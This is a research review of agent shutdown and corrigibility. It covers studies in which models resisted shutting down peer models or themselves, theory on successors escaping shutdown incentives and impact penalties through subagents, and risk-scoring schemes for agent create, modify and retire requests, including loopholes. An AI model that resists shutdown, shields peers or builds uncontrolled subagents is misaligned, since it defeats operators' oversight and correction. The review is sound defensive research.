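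All seven models sometimes acted to protect the other model. The highest rates were 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash in one scenario, towards a model it had worked well with, and up to 97% for Gemini 3 Pro in another. The behaviour was weaker towards models with a record of poor cooperation, but it didn't disappear. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and told the user that the shutdown would be unethical, which still obstructs the operator but lets them know it is happening.

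Gemini 3 Pro also acted against its own shutdown more often when it knew of a peer model, in 31% of trials on average compared with 1% when it didn't.

AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language news item relaying a report in the German newspaper *Bild*, reports that researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford told agents to oversee another system and shut it down if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases. Without the models, prompts and number of trials, this result is harder to assess and can't be compared with the Californian figures.

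The meaning of this behaviour is disputed. Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause. Their possible explanations include role-playing, patterns copied from human writing, a model applying its safety training against harm too broadly, and a real motive to preserve others. Fortune (2026) also reports that they suggested "something resembling AI solidarity".

Earlier work on self-preservation gives a reason for caution. Kahn reports that researchers at Google DeepMind traced most of that behaviour to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was, and that it almost disappeared without such language. Song replies that her prompts contained none. That answers the objection, but her models did read a fictional company's files about their working relationship with the other model, and files that describe a trusted partner could still invite role-play. Song's team also found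 the behaviour when it ran one scenario in two ordinary agent programs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an artificial test program can't be the whole explanation.

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the broader question of whether models treat other models as things that can be benefited or harmed. They tested five models in seven settings and often saw behaviour consistent with such regard, most of all in Claude Opus 4.8. They stress that the results don't establish what causes this behaviour. It would help to test whether models protect human colleagues from dismissal just as often, because if they do, loyalty among AI systems is a poor explanation.

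The right remedy depends on the cause. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding models' identities from the agents that evaluate them. This could help if evaluators favour their own model families, and Cassel and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for theirs. It would do less to counter the effect of a good working relationship, which strengthened the behaviour in Song's tests, unless the runtime also hid that history.

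In the OpenClaw test, by contrast, an agent stopped its sibling as soon as someone told it to. But that agent received a direct order about a price tracker, while Song's models had to infer how their work would affect a model they had a history with. An agent may therefore be too ready to stop a sibling in one setting and too reluctant in another. A runtime can avoid relying on the agent's judgement in either case. In the payment example, the runtime could read the test results directly, apply a fixed failure threshold and carry out the shutdown itself, without telling the checking child what a failed test would lead to.

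## Will a safe agent build a safe successor?

A runtime can stop only the agents it runs. An agent that can write and run code might build another agent outside the runtime, so it matters whether the first agent has a reason to. Alignment theorists studied that question before language-model agents existed. Most of their results concern an idealized agent that gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility, and always takes the action with the highest expected score.

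### What corrigibility requires

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. It must let them alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems, so it may create only corrigible agents.

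An idealized agent isn't corrigible by default. Suppose it scores outcomes by the number of payments that go through. If someone turns it off, fewer payments will go through, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown even if it has no wish to survive. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a later version with a different goal would process fewer payments.

A programmer could add penalties for resisting, but the agent would still gain by finding a kind of resistance that the penalty's definition misses. Soares and colleagues would rather have an agent with no incentive to look for one. They study a simple case in which the programmers have a shutdown button, and the agent should:

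1. shut down if someone presses the button
2. not prevent anyone from pressing it
3. not press it or cause someone else to press it
4. build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal

### Why utility indifference doesn't reach the successor

One obvious design gives the agent its normal score, U_N, if nobody presses the shutdown button and a separate score, U_S, if somebody does. The agent will try to prevent a press if U_S is too low and to cause one if it is too high.

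Utility indifference adds a correction that makes the two cases equally valuable. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, adapted from a technique by Stuart Armstrong, the agent takes an action *a* before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. Its score after a press is U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term adds the value the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. The agent then won't sacrifice any value to make a press more or less likely.

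Arbital's *Utility indifference* aims for an agent that also wants to keep its switch working when it can modify itself. The correction defeats that aim. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose, using invented numbers, that making the machinery obey the shutdown button lowers normal utility by one point, while machinery that keeps running after a press lowers shutdown utility by 1,000 points.

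| | Machinery that stops | Machinery that keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score with no press | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction, f(a) | 99 | 1,100 |
| Corrected score after a press | 99 | 100 |

The correction compensates the agent for the 1,000-point loss, so it expects 100 points instead of 99 whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore builds machinery that keeps running. It makes the same choice however small the saving and however large the harm. The machinery could also be a child agent.

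Indifference also gives the agent an odd reason to press its own button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it gets 5 points on average. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The formula gives this plan 10 points, so the agent builds the arm.

Armstrong's own version avoids the machinery problem, but Soares and colleagues say it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs. They also doubt that "pass on shutdown behaviour, and otherwise pursue the normal goal" is precise enough, because it doesn't specify how much the agent should give up to pass the behaviour on. An agent that would give up anything might use all its resources checking its successors again and again.

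*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) later presented a safety layer that idealized agents have an incentive to protect. Its proof covers a large set of "non-hostile" universes, and Holtman warns that forces in a hostile universe could break the layer. An agent that reads text from attackers may well be in a hostile universe.

### An agent that can rewrite its own goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what an idealized agent would do if it could change itself at any time. Each action in the model both makes a move in the world and sets the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that the agent will use from the next step.

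Their example is a chess-playing agent that gets a reward for winning. A bug in the text interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1. Whether it submits the command depends on how it values the future. Suppose good play is worth 0.5 a turn on average, careless play is worth 0.1, and each turn counts 90% as much as the one before. A steady score of s is then worth s/(1 − 0.9), or 10s, in total.

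| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later moves to come from | Value without the edit | Value with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Either its present or its changed policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its changed policy | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent edits its utility function because it expects to give itself the highest score afterwards. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing the same moves after the edit, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that the edit would make it stop trying to win. It leaves its utility function alone because that outcome is worse by its current goal.

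The agent must therefore judge the future by its present goals and also predict how the change will affect its later behaviour. The ignorant agent does only the first. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original goal, every policy it changes to will also be the best for that goal, at least in the situations it reaches.

The proof assumes that the agent always takes the action it believes is best and knows what each modification will do. It also assumes that the agent's utility function and beliefs about the world don't depend on which modifications it has made. The result doesn't cover an agent tampering with its own inputs, so the chess agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

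"Safe" here means only that the original goal survives. If the programmers specified the wrong goal, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to change it, so it isn't corrigible. It may also modify itself to stop learning if learning would change its goal, or to stop exploring if exploring would lower its expected score.

### Small errors can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption of perfect choice. Their agent may choose an action that falls short of the best by up to ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the most it can lose is about

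min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

where γ is the discount, or how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.01 at the first step but can reach about 1 by step 45. By step 67 it can reach 10, which is everything the agent could have gained.

The growth comes from discounting. Losing one point after 44 steps counts as a loss of only about 0.01 today, so an edit that causes it looks like a tiny mistake. Errors of knowledge don't build up like this. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a utility function that is off by 0.01 loses at most about 0.2 with the same discount, however long it runs.

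These are worst cases, and the model doesn't include any way for people to correct the agent. But the model is closer to language-model agents than Everitt and colleagues' model is, because no language model always chooses the best action. It also gives a theoretical reason to compare each new version of an agent with the original, not just with its parent.

### A penalty that doesn't follow the child

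Some researchers hoped to limit an agent with an impact penalty, which reduces its reward for causing large side effects. A well-known version, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue some other goal. The idea is that an agent that suddenly becomes able to do many other things has probably gained too much power. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows that an agent can escape the penalty by building another agent.

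In his example, a robot on a grid moves one square at a time and earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could reach a red button if it tried. If the red button is eight moves away and the discount is 0.9, that ability has a value of 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Moving one square closer raises the value to about 0.48. Under the "stepwise inaction" baseline, the runtime compares each move with doing nothing on that turn, so the penalty for that step is about 0.05.

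The robot can avoid the penalty as follows:

1. It assembles a second robot, without legs, from parts lying next to it. The first robot could still reach the red button in eight moves, so the penalty is zero.
2. It programs the second robot to wait for two turns and then do whatever the first robot's goal requires. The distance is still eight moves.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the second robot on. The two-turn wait means that the second robot can't get in its way yet, so the penalty is still zero.
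4. It does nothing from then on. Doing nothing is the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

The payment system could have the same gap. If a penalty counts only the changes the parent itself makes to production, the parent can avoid it by starting a child and letting the child deploy.

One reply is to change the baseline and compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, the agent then can't avoid the penalty by building a subagent, provided the penalty measures the state of the world and not what one particular agent could do.

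With attainable utility preservation, the new baseline only partly works. The second robot still isn't allowed to press the red button, but it can walk past it because the first robot remains eight moves away. This loophole exists only if the second robot doesn't take orders. If it did, the first robot could order it to press the button, and the penalty would rise. The penalty therefore gives an agent a reason to build agents it can't control, which is the opposite of what an operator would want.

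Another reply is to include a measure that changes when the agent creates a subagent. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong answers that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he suspects is impossible. He adds that the penalty for creating a subagent must also exceed the penalties the agent avoids later.

The problem is easier for a runtime, because it starts most child agents itself and can attribute their actions to the parent. But it still has to detect agents started through a shell command. Armstrong also points out that the loophole doesn't depend on subagents. If the first robot could block itself from turning, it could walk straight past the red button without ever being able to press it.

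### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A parent might accept only successors that it can prove are safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve others like them. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that, for agents that reason by formal proof, trusting a successor means being able to prove that the successor's conclusions will be true.

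Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from a fixed set of axioms that the action is safe. (The Gödel machine applies a similar rule to its own edits.) The agent considers building a successor that uses the same axioms. It can't check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it needs the general principle that anything these axioms prove is true.

By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a set of axioms that proves "if these axioms prove X, then X is true" also proves X. This holds for any statement X, so axioms that guaranteed their own reliability for every statement would prove even that 2 + 2 = 5. Unless its axioms are inconsistent, an agent therefore can't prove that everything proved by a successor that reasons exactly as it does is true. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor has the same problem, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

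This obstacle applies only to trust based on proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't affect agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. Language-model agents rarely prove anything about the agents they create, so Löb's theorem won't stop them from starting copies. But a parent checking a child that runs the same model may make the same mistakes as the child.

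### A guarantee that builds in the inheritance

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a guarantee that extends to agents that create other agents. Instead of one score, the agent has five, which measure whether it defers to a person, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and does its task. It adds the scores with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer.

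In a single round, the agent can act at once, wait for approval or switch itself off. Waiting scores +1 for deference, while acting at once or switching off scores −1. The truth and task scores run from −1 to 1, and the scores for the off switch and irreversible effects run from −1 to 0. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, in the order above, satisfy the conditions of the proof if the penalty for irreversible effects is all or nothing. If the agent waits and everything else goes as badly as possible, its total is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. If it acts at once and everything else goes perfectly, its total is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so it always waits.

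Nayebi's multi-round version includes an action that starts a new agent from given code, weights or a prompt. An agent counts as corrigible only if every agent it creates is corrigible too. The theorem meets this condition by definition, because the action always gives the new agent the same five scores as its creator. Nayebi's guarantee therefore covers a system in which the agent has to pass on its values. He doesn't show that a corrigible agent would choose to do so, which was the difficulty Soares and colleagues found. Building this requirement into a runtime is sensible, but it covers only agents created through that runtime.

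If the agent has learned its scores exactly and plans perfectly, the chance of a violation is zero. With errors, the upper limit on that chance grows quickly with the number of rounds. For the weights alone to be enough, each round must also count for less than half as much as the one before, or less than a third if the impact penalty is all or nothing. If each round counts for 0.3 times as much as the one before, the upper limit contains a factor of about 72,600 after ten rounds and about 12 billion after 20, so the errors would have to be tiny for the guarantee to be useful. For agents that give the future more weight, Nayebi proposes capping the size of the rewards.

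Even a perfectly corrigible agent can do harm if its human overseer approves everything. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are separate properties. His result that the agent is also beneficial assumes that the overseer turns it off whenever the evidence suggests that continuing would be worse than stopping.

### Checking an agent after someone has changed it

An attacker might overwrite the five scores, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that runs an arbitrary program and misbehaves only if the program finishes, because no general test can predict whether a program will finish. It is still possible to prove that a particular agent is safe, as it is for a particular permission system of the kind Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied.

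Nayebi then limits the question to a fixed number of steps. The checker simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to the results to protect private data, and classifies the agent as safe if the estimated violation rate is below one in four. Nayebi presents this as an efficient test of whether the chance of a violation within those steps is exactly zero.

The test doesn't establish that. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass, and adding runs would make it even more likely to pass. The payment-queue agent, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action on each of 200 calls a night, would also pass, though it would misbehave on about 2% of nights. A more modest claim would be easier to defend. If an agent completes 3,000 independent simulations without a violation, the checker can be about 95% confident that its true violation rate is below one in 1,000.

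This kind of check also misses anything that happens after the last simulated step. The second robot in Armstrong's example would look harmless in a two-turn test.

### From idealized agents to language models

The undecidability result doesn't depend on rationality, so it applies to language-model agents that can run arbitrary programs. The results about utility need stronger assumptions. Soares and colleagues' argument predicts what an agent will do only if the agent's choices are consistent enough for a stable utility function to describe them, and the agent works out that shutdown would lower its utility. A language-model agent may lack that consistency and choose differently when someone rewords its task.

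Everitt and colleagues' result also requires the agent to predict how an edit will change its later behaviour. The coding agent that stored bug-fixing strategies and then refused fewer harmful requests looks more like the agent they call ignorant, because its procedure had no step for predicting how the notes would affect its refusals.

Agents could come to exploit Armstrong's loophole without ever reasoning about it. If training rewards agents for a low penalty, and the penalty doesn't count what their child agents do, training could favour agents that delegate the penalized work.

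Nayebi's guarantee would require accurate measurements of all five scores. He suggests, for example, measuring deference by the probability the model assigns to a token that makes it stop. He acknowledges that the methods for measuring truthfulness and impact work on chats of about 4,000 tokens, and agents working for hours with tools will need better data.

Language-model agents have one advantage that the idealized models leave out. A parent usually creates a child by starting the same model again, so the child automatically inherits any tendency to accept shutdown that comes from training. However, the parent or the runtime has to copy over any rule that is only in the parent's instructions. In the payment example, if "stop when the operator asks" is only in the parent's prompt and isn't copied, the patch-writing child will start without it.

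## How can a runtime score the risk of these operations?

When an agent asks to create, modify or deactivate another agent, the runtime can allow the request, refuse it or send it to a person for approval. A person can't review every request when agents make many of them, so several researchers propose giving agents or requests a risk score and having a person review only those that score above a threshold.

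Suppose the parent in the payment example makes three requests: to create a helper that can only read logs, to edit its own instructions, and to retire the checking child before that child has tested the patch. Most operators would allow the first, want to read the second, and refuse the third. A useful score should at least rank them in that order, from lowest risk to highest. A score may rate the agent making the request, the request itself, or the steps that led up to it, and whether it ranks the requests correctly depends on which of these it rates.

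### Scoring the agent

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, score the agent. MI9 is a framework for supervising agents while they run, and its Agency-Risk Index determines how closely it supervises each one. The index has three dimensions:

- autonomy, or how far the agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself
- adaptability, or how far it changes its behaviour in response to feedback
- continuity, or how much it keeps from one session to the next

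Each dimension has four criteria, scored from 0 to 3, so a dimension can total 12. The index is

(autonomy/12 + adaptability/12 + continuity/12) / 3

An index of up to 0.25 puts an agent in the first tier, up to 0.50 in the second, up to 0.75 in the third, and anything higher in the fourth. Agents in higher tiers get closer monitoring and harsher restrictions for the same violation.

As an invented example, suppose the parent's totals are 9, 6 and 3. Its index is (0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25)/3 = 0.50, the upper limit of the second tier. The parent then edits its instructions so that it tries new strategies and learns from the results, which raises adaptability from 6 to 9. The index rises to 0.58 and the parent moves up a tier. A single extra point would also have moved it up a tier.

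The ability to create agents counts towards only one of the twelve criteria, which covers how an agent coordinates resources. An agent that runs several tools in parallel scores 2 on it, and one that delegates to subagents scores 3. Delegation therefore adds one point out of 36, or about 0.03.

No criterion covers what the agent can damage. If the runtime gave the patch-writing child a key to production, the child's index would stay the same. MI9 does factor in damage later, when it selects a response to a violation. A sample table for that decision includes ratings for factors such as the money at risk and how hard the harm is to reverse.

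### Watching agents multiply

MI9 also records what agents do. Its adapters translate events from different agent frameworks into one format, which includes a "subagent.spawn" event for the creation of a child agent. Each event carries the agent's identity and risk tier, so an operator can write rules that apply only to certain tiers.

A delegation graph records which permissions each child agent received and from whom. The runtime checks each transfer against a table of which agents may pass on which permissions. Permissions also expire. If the runtime restricts a parent agent, it can also withdraw permissions from the children, so that the parent can't use the children to get around the restriction.

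In one example, a trading agent in the highest tier starts creating subagents at three times its normal rate, and MI9 withdraws the agent's write access to the trading tools. The rate triggers this response, and no single creation in this example has its own score. An agent started through a shell command might not produce a spawn event, because coverage depends on what each framework reports, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

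MI9 was tested on 1,033 invented scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and judged the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the governance logs. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two existing monitoring tools combined with a policy engine. It blocked far fewer, about 58% of attempts, compared with 12% and 2% for the other two.

Models wrote both the scenarios and the logs, so the test shows how the framework handles violations that a model can imagine, described in the framework's own terms. It contains little on lifecycle operations, since only nine scenarios involved privilege escalation and none of the listed attack types concerns creating or retiring agents. Wang and colleagues say MI9 still needs testing in live systems. For an irreversible action, such as deploying a faulty patch, the blocking rate matters more than the detection rate.

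### Scoring a flaw in an agent system

Security teams already score software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP, a non-profit organization for software security, has adapted it for agents. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the ordinary CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

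B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 if protections are weak, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

The ten factors are autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changeable identity, multi-agent interaction and self-modification. An agent scores 0.5 for self-modification if it can update only its own prompts or settings, and 1 if it can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code. For multi-agent interaction, it scores 0.5 for limited coordination with one or two known agents and 1 for complex orchestration.

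In one of OWASP's own examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The attack is difficult and does little direct harm, so the CVSS score is only 2.1. Six factors, including self-modification, count as 1 and autonomy counts as 0.5, so F is 6.5. With T at 0.97 and M at 1, the calculation is

2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.08

which rounds to 7.1. The flaw has moved from "low" severity past "medium" to "high". OWASP draws a sensible conclusion from cases like this, which is that restricting the agent will help more than fixing the original flaw.

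The result depends heavily on the judgement that the assistant is fully self-modifying. The assistant has no tools in this example, and it gets that rating because it "updates its own goal state". Under OWASP's definitions, this looks closer to 0.5. With that value, F is 6.0 and the score is 6.7, which is only "medium".

Self-modification also adds less to the score when the flaw is already serious, because the formula adds part of the gap between the flaw's own score and 10. In another example, an attacker takes over an agent that directs others, and the score rises only from 9.4 to 10.0 even though F is 9.5. Adding full self-modification raises the score by about 0.77 points for a flaw rated 2.1, but by only 0.06 for one rated 9.4. This scaling is reasonable for deciding which flaws to fix first, but it makes AIVSS a poor guide to how dangerous it is to let an agent modify itself.

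### Passing risk from one agent to another

In July 2026, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, proposed a score for banks that includes an agent's tools:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the worst harm a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10, and A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is the total weight of its tools. A tool that reads internal data weighs 0.5, one that reads outside data 1, one that makes reversible changes 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes 5. The total can't exceed 20, so the highest possible score is 38. A score of at least 28.5 puts an agent in Tier 1, the highest-risk tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in Tier 3.

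Suppose the payment parent has an impact of 9, an autonomy of 4 and tools with a total weight of 11 (again, invented values). Its score is 0.6 × 36 + 0.4 × 11 = 26.0, in the middle tier. The list of tools has no entry for creating or editing agents. If the operator counts the permission to create agents as an irreversible tool, the score rises only to 28.0, still in the middle tier.

The cap on tools prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. In one example, an indexing agent with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj also claim to prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but this isn't quite true. An agent with an impact of 5, an autonomy of 4 and no tools scores 12.0, but with 16 internal read-only tools it scores 15.2 and enters the middle tier. The proof holds only for agents whose impact and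 autonomy add almost nothing to the score.

The second part of the scheme connects the agents in a graph, with an arrow from each agent to any agent that uses its output. If an agent fails its behavioural test, the score of every agent downstream rises by 15 points for each failed agent upstream of it and 5 for each blocked one. In a simulation with 17 bank agents, the researchers made a trading agent fail. A report-formatting agent downstream had one failed and two blocked agents upstream, so its score rose from 4.8 to 29.8.

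The runtime blocks every agent downstream of a failure, whatever its score. If it used these totals to decide, an agent with a high score of its own, such as the trading agent with 35.2, would always be blocked. In the simulation, the runtime blocked six agents and left ten running. That outcome follows directly from the rule, so the simulation confirms that the code works but doesn't show that the blocked agents were dangerous.

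The graph can't contain loops, but a parent and its child form one because the parent writes the child's task and then reads the child's report. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle loops by adding a separate copy of each agent for every round of the exchange, up to a fixed limit. With four agents and ten rounds, the graph would have 40 entries.

### Scoring a single request

A request-level score rates the action that the agent is about to take. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) calculates risk by multiplying the probability of harm by its impact and by the exposure (how many assets or people the action affects). The paper calls the formula schematic and gives no values for lifecycle operations. The values below are invented.

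| Request | Probability of harm | Impact, 1 to 10 | Systems exposed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a log-reading helper | 0.001 | 2 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Edit own instructions | 0.01 | 6 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Retire the checking child | 0.05 | 8 | 1 | 0.40 |

These numbers were chosen to put the requests in the right order. If the probability for the edit were 3% instead of 1%, its risk would be 0.54 and it would rank above retiring the checking child. An operator with no record of past edits cannot tell whether the probability is 1% or 3%.

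Specific risk scores for creating, modifying or deactivating agents are hard to find. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a runtime that gives each action one of five risk levels, from "none" to "critical". The runtime sorts actions into eleven types, such as deleting a file or running a shell command, but none is for creating, editing or stopping an agent. Creating an agent from the command line would presumably count as running a shell command, and editing an agent's instruction file as writing a file.

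Most published risk scores apply to an agent that can create, modify or deactivate other agents, not to each operation it performs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates agents from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including control over other agents.

| Scheme | What receives a value | Value |
|---|---|---|
| MI9 | Delegating to subagents | 3 out of 3 on one of twelve criteria |
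| AIVSS | Changing own prompts or settings | 0.5 out of 1 on one of ten factors |
| AIVSS | Changing tools or control flow, or writing and running code | 1 out of 1 on the same factor |
| ARC | Supervising other agents | 2 out of 3 on one of twelve dimensions |
| ARC | Directing a whole fleet of agents | 3 out of 3 on the same dimension |

Some runtimes could do without a score for such requests. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an agent may change a skill it has loaded only if a person approves. The runtime records the attempt and the decision, and an approved change has to pass a new check before the next session. This takes some of the reviewer's time, but the runtime doesn't need a risk threshold.

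### Scoring the steps that came before

Whether a request is dangerous can depend on the steps that came before it. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues proposed scoring requests with "policies on paths", where the path is everything the agent has done so far in its task. Before each action, a policy takes as input the agent's identity, its path, the proposed action, and a record of relevant facts about all the agents in the organization. It returns a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would break a rule.

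The same inputs must always give the same number, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision. The runtime combines the policies' scores, p₁, p₂ and so on, into

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

It then lets the action through, stops the task, or pauses for something in between, such as a person's approval.

One of their policies concerns sending data outside the organization. Its score is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, divided by the maximum sensitivity. Another policy's score rises steadily with the number of steps. Suppose an operator uses a sensitivity scale from 0 to 4, sets a limit of 100 steps, and extends the first policy to cover creating a helper with an internet connection. The parent agent asks for such a helper at step 40.

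| What the parent has read | Data policy | Step policy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documentation only | 0/4 = 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Customer records, sensitivity 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 − 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.85 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the runtime would allow the helper in the first case and stop for approval in the second. An ordinary permission check would treat both requests the same way.

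A path can also show whether a required step has happened. For example, one policy returns 1 if a high-risk agent tries to act outside the organization without prior human approval. An operator could write a similar policy for the checking child that returns 1 if the parent tries to retire the child before it has given a verdict, and 0 afterwards. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that likewise checks each action against the session so far before the action runs.

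When an agent delegates work to a child agent, the path has to carry over. If the parent has read customer records and creates a helper with an empty path, a policy based only on the helper's path will assign a low risk score when the helper sends data out. Kaptein and colleagues keep a shared record that could prevent this, and they think a child's most sensitive data should count towards its parent's later scores. They say that how much else should pass between parent and child is an unsolved problem.

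Combining scores can also exaggerate risk. The formula for v gives the probability of breaking at least one rule only if the rules are independent. If two policies both return 0.5 because of the same customer record, the combined score is 0.75, although there is only one danger. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64, which is enough to stop an action that every policy scored as low risk. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies without enforcement first to find such cases.

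### The three requests compared

The table applies each scheme to the parent's three requests. The MI9 index of 0.50, the figures from the request formula and the helper's score in the third row all come from the invented values above. The helper's score assumes an impact of 2, an autonomy of 2 and one internal read-only tool.

| Scheme | Create a log-reading helper | Edit own instructions | Retire the checking child early |
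|---|---|---|---|
| MI9's index for the parent | 0.50 | 0.50 until someone scores the agent again | 0.50 |
| AIVSS | Raises the multi-agent factor, if anything | Raises the self-modification factor | No factor covers it |
| *Recursive Governance* | The helper gets its own score of 2.6, in the lowest tier | The runtime suspends the parent for review | No penalty |
| ARC | Highest-risk tier | Highest-risk tier | Highest-risk tier |
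| Request formula | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Policies on paths | Depends on what the parent has read | 1 at the start of the next task | 1, if someone has written a policy for it |

MI9's index and ARC rate the agent, so they don't distinguish between its requests. ARC puts the parent in its highest tier because the parent can take irreversible actions, and it assigns a multi-agent system the highest tier of any agent in it. The request for the log-reading helper therefore gets the same treatment as the attempt to retire the checking child. MI9 can distinguish the two requests with additional rules, since it records spawn events and lets an organization define other events, such as retirement.

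Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme handles creation better, because it registers each new agent with its own score. But even an agent in the lowest tier needs 50 recorded runs to establish how it normally reasons, which makes little sense for a helper that reads one log and ends. The runtime also suspends any agent whose edited prompt no longer matches the registered hash, whether the edit was good or bad.

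The scheme has no status for a retired agent, which could be exploited. If the checking child fails its behavioural test, the runtime blocks the parent because the parent uses the child's reports. As the rule is written, deleting the child from the graph would unblock the parent, because the child was the only failed agent upstream of it.

Only the request formula and policies on paths rank early retirement as the most serious of the three, or at least as serious as the edit. Both require a person to recognize the danger first, when choosing the formula's numbers or writing the policy. Policies on paths can also distinguish retiring the checking child early from retiring it after its verdict. The request formula could do this only if somebody adjusted the probability each time.

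### Weak points in the numbers

Most of the weights come from judgement. OWASP calls its lowest value for M, 0.67, a provisional anchor, and nobody has yet checked this multiplier against experience. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe the cap of 20 on tools as a choice made for their simulation. Such choices can change a score substantially. With strong protections, OWASP's score for an attack on an orchestrating agent falls from 10.0, the top of the scale, to 6.7, which is "medium".

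An average can hide one extreme factor. A temporary child that scores 3 on all four of MI9's autonomy criteria and 0 on everything else has an index of 12/36, or 0.33. That puts it in the second-lowest tier, even though it acts without any human review. OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores across different flaws, because the gap between 5 and 6 doesn't mean the same as the gap between 9 and 10. But the same objection applies to the ten ratings that the AIVSS formula adds up.

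ARC avoids this problem by putting any agent with at least one 3 in the highest-risk tier. In one example, a system that supports human decisions averages only 1.42 but gets the strictest controls because it handles regulated data. The average never affects the result, although Liu and colleagues say they keep it to separate low from medium risk. An agent with any 2 is already at medium risk or above, and an agent with only 1s averages exactly 1.

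Even with a simple rule, people may score the same agent differently, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, they describe transaction agents as executing payments and purchases, but give them 1 for "action authority", the score for an agent that only reads or advises. The rubric gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions, which would move these agents from medium to high risk.

Scores also go out of date when agents change. An ARC assessment is a snapshot, so users have to repeat it after a significant change. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes recording an agent's declared authority before deployment and at each release. This would show a reviewer what changed between versions, but not what an agent changed in its own files after a release.

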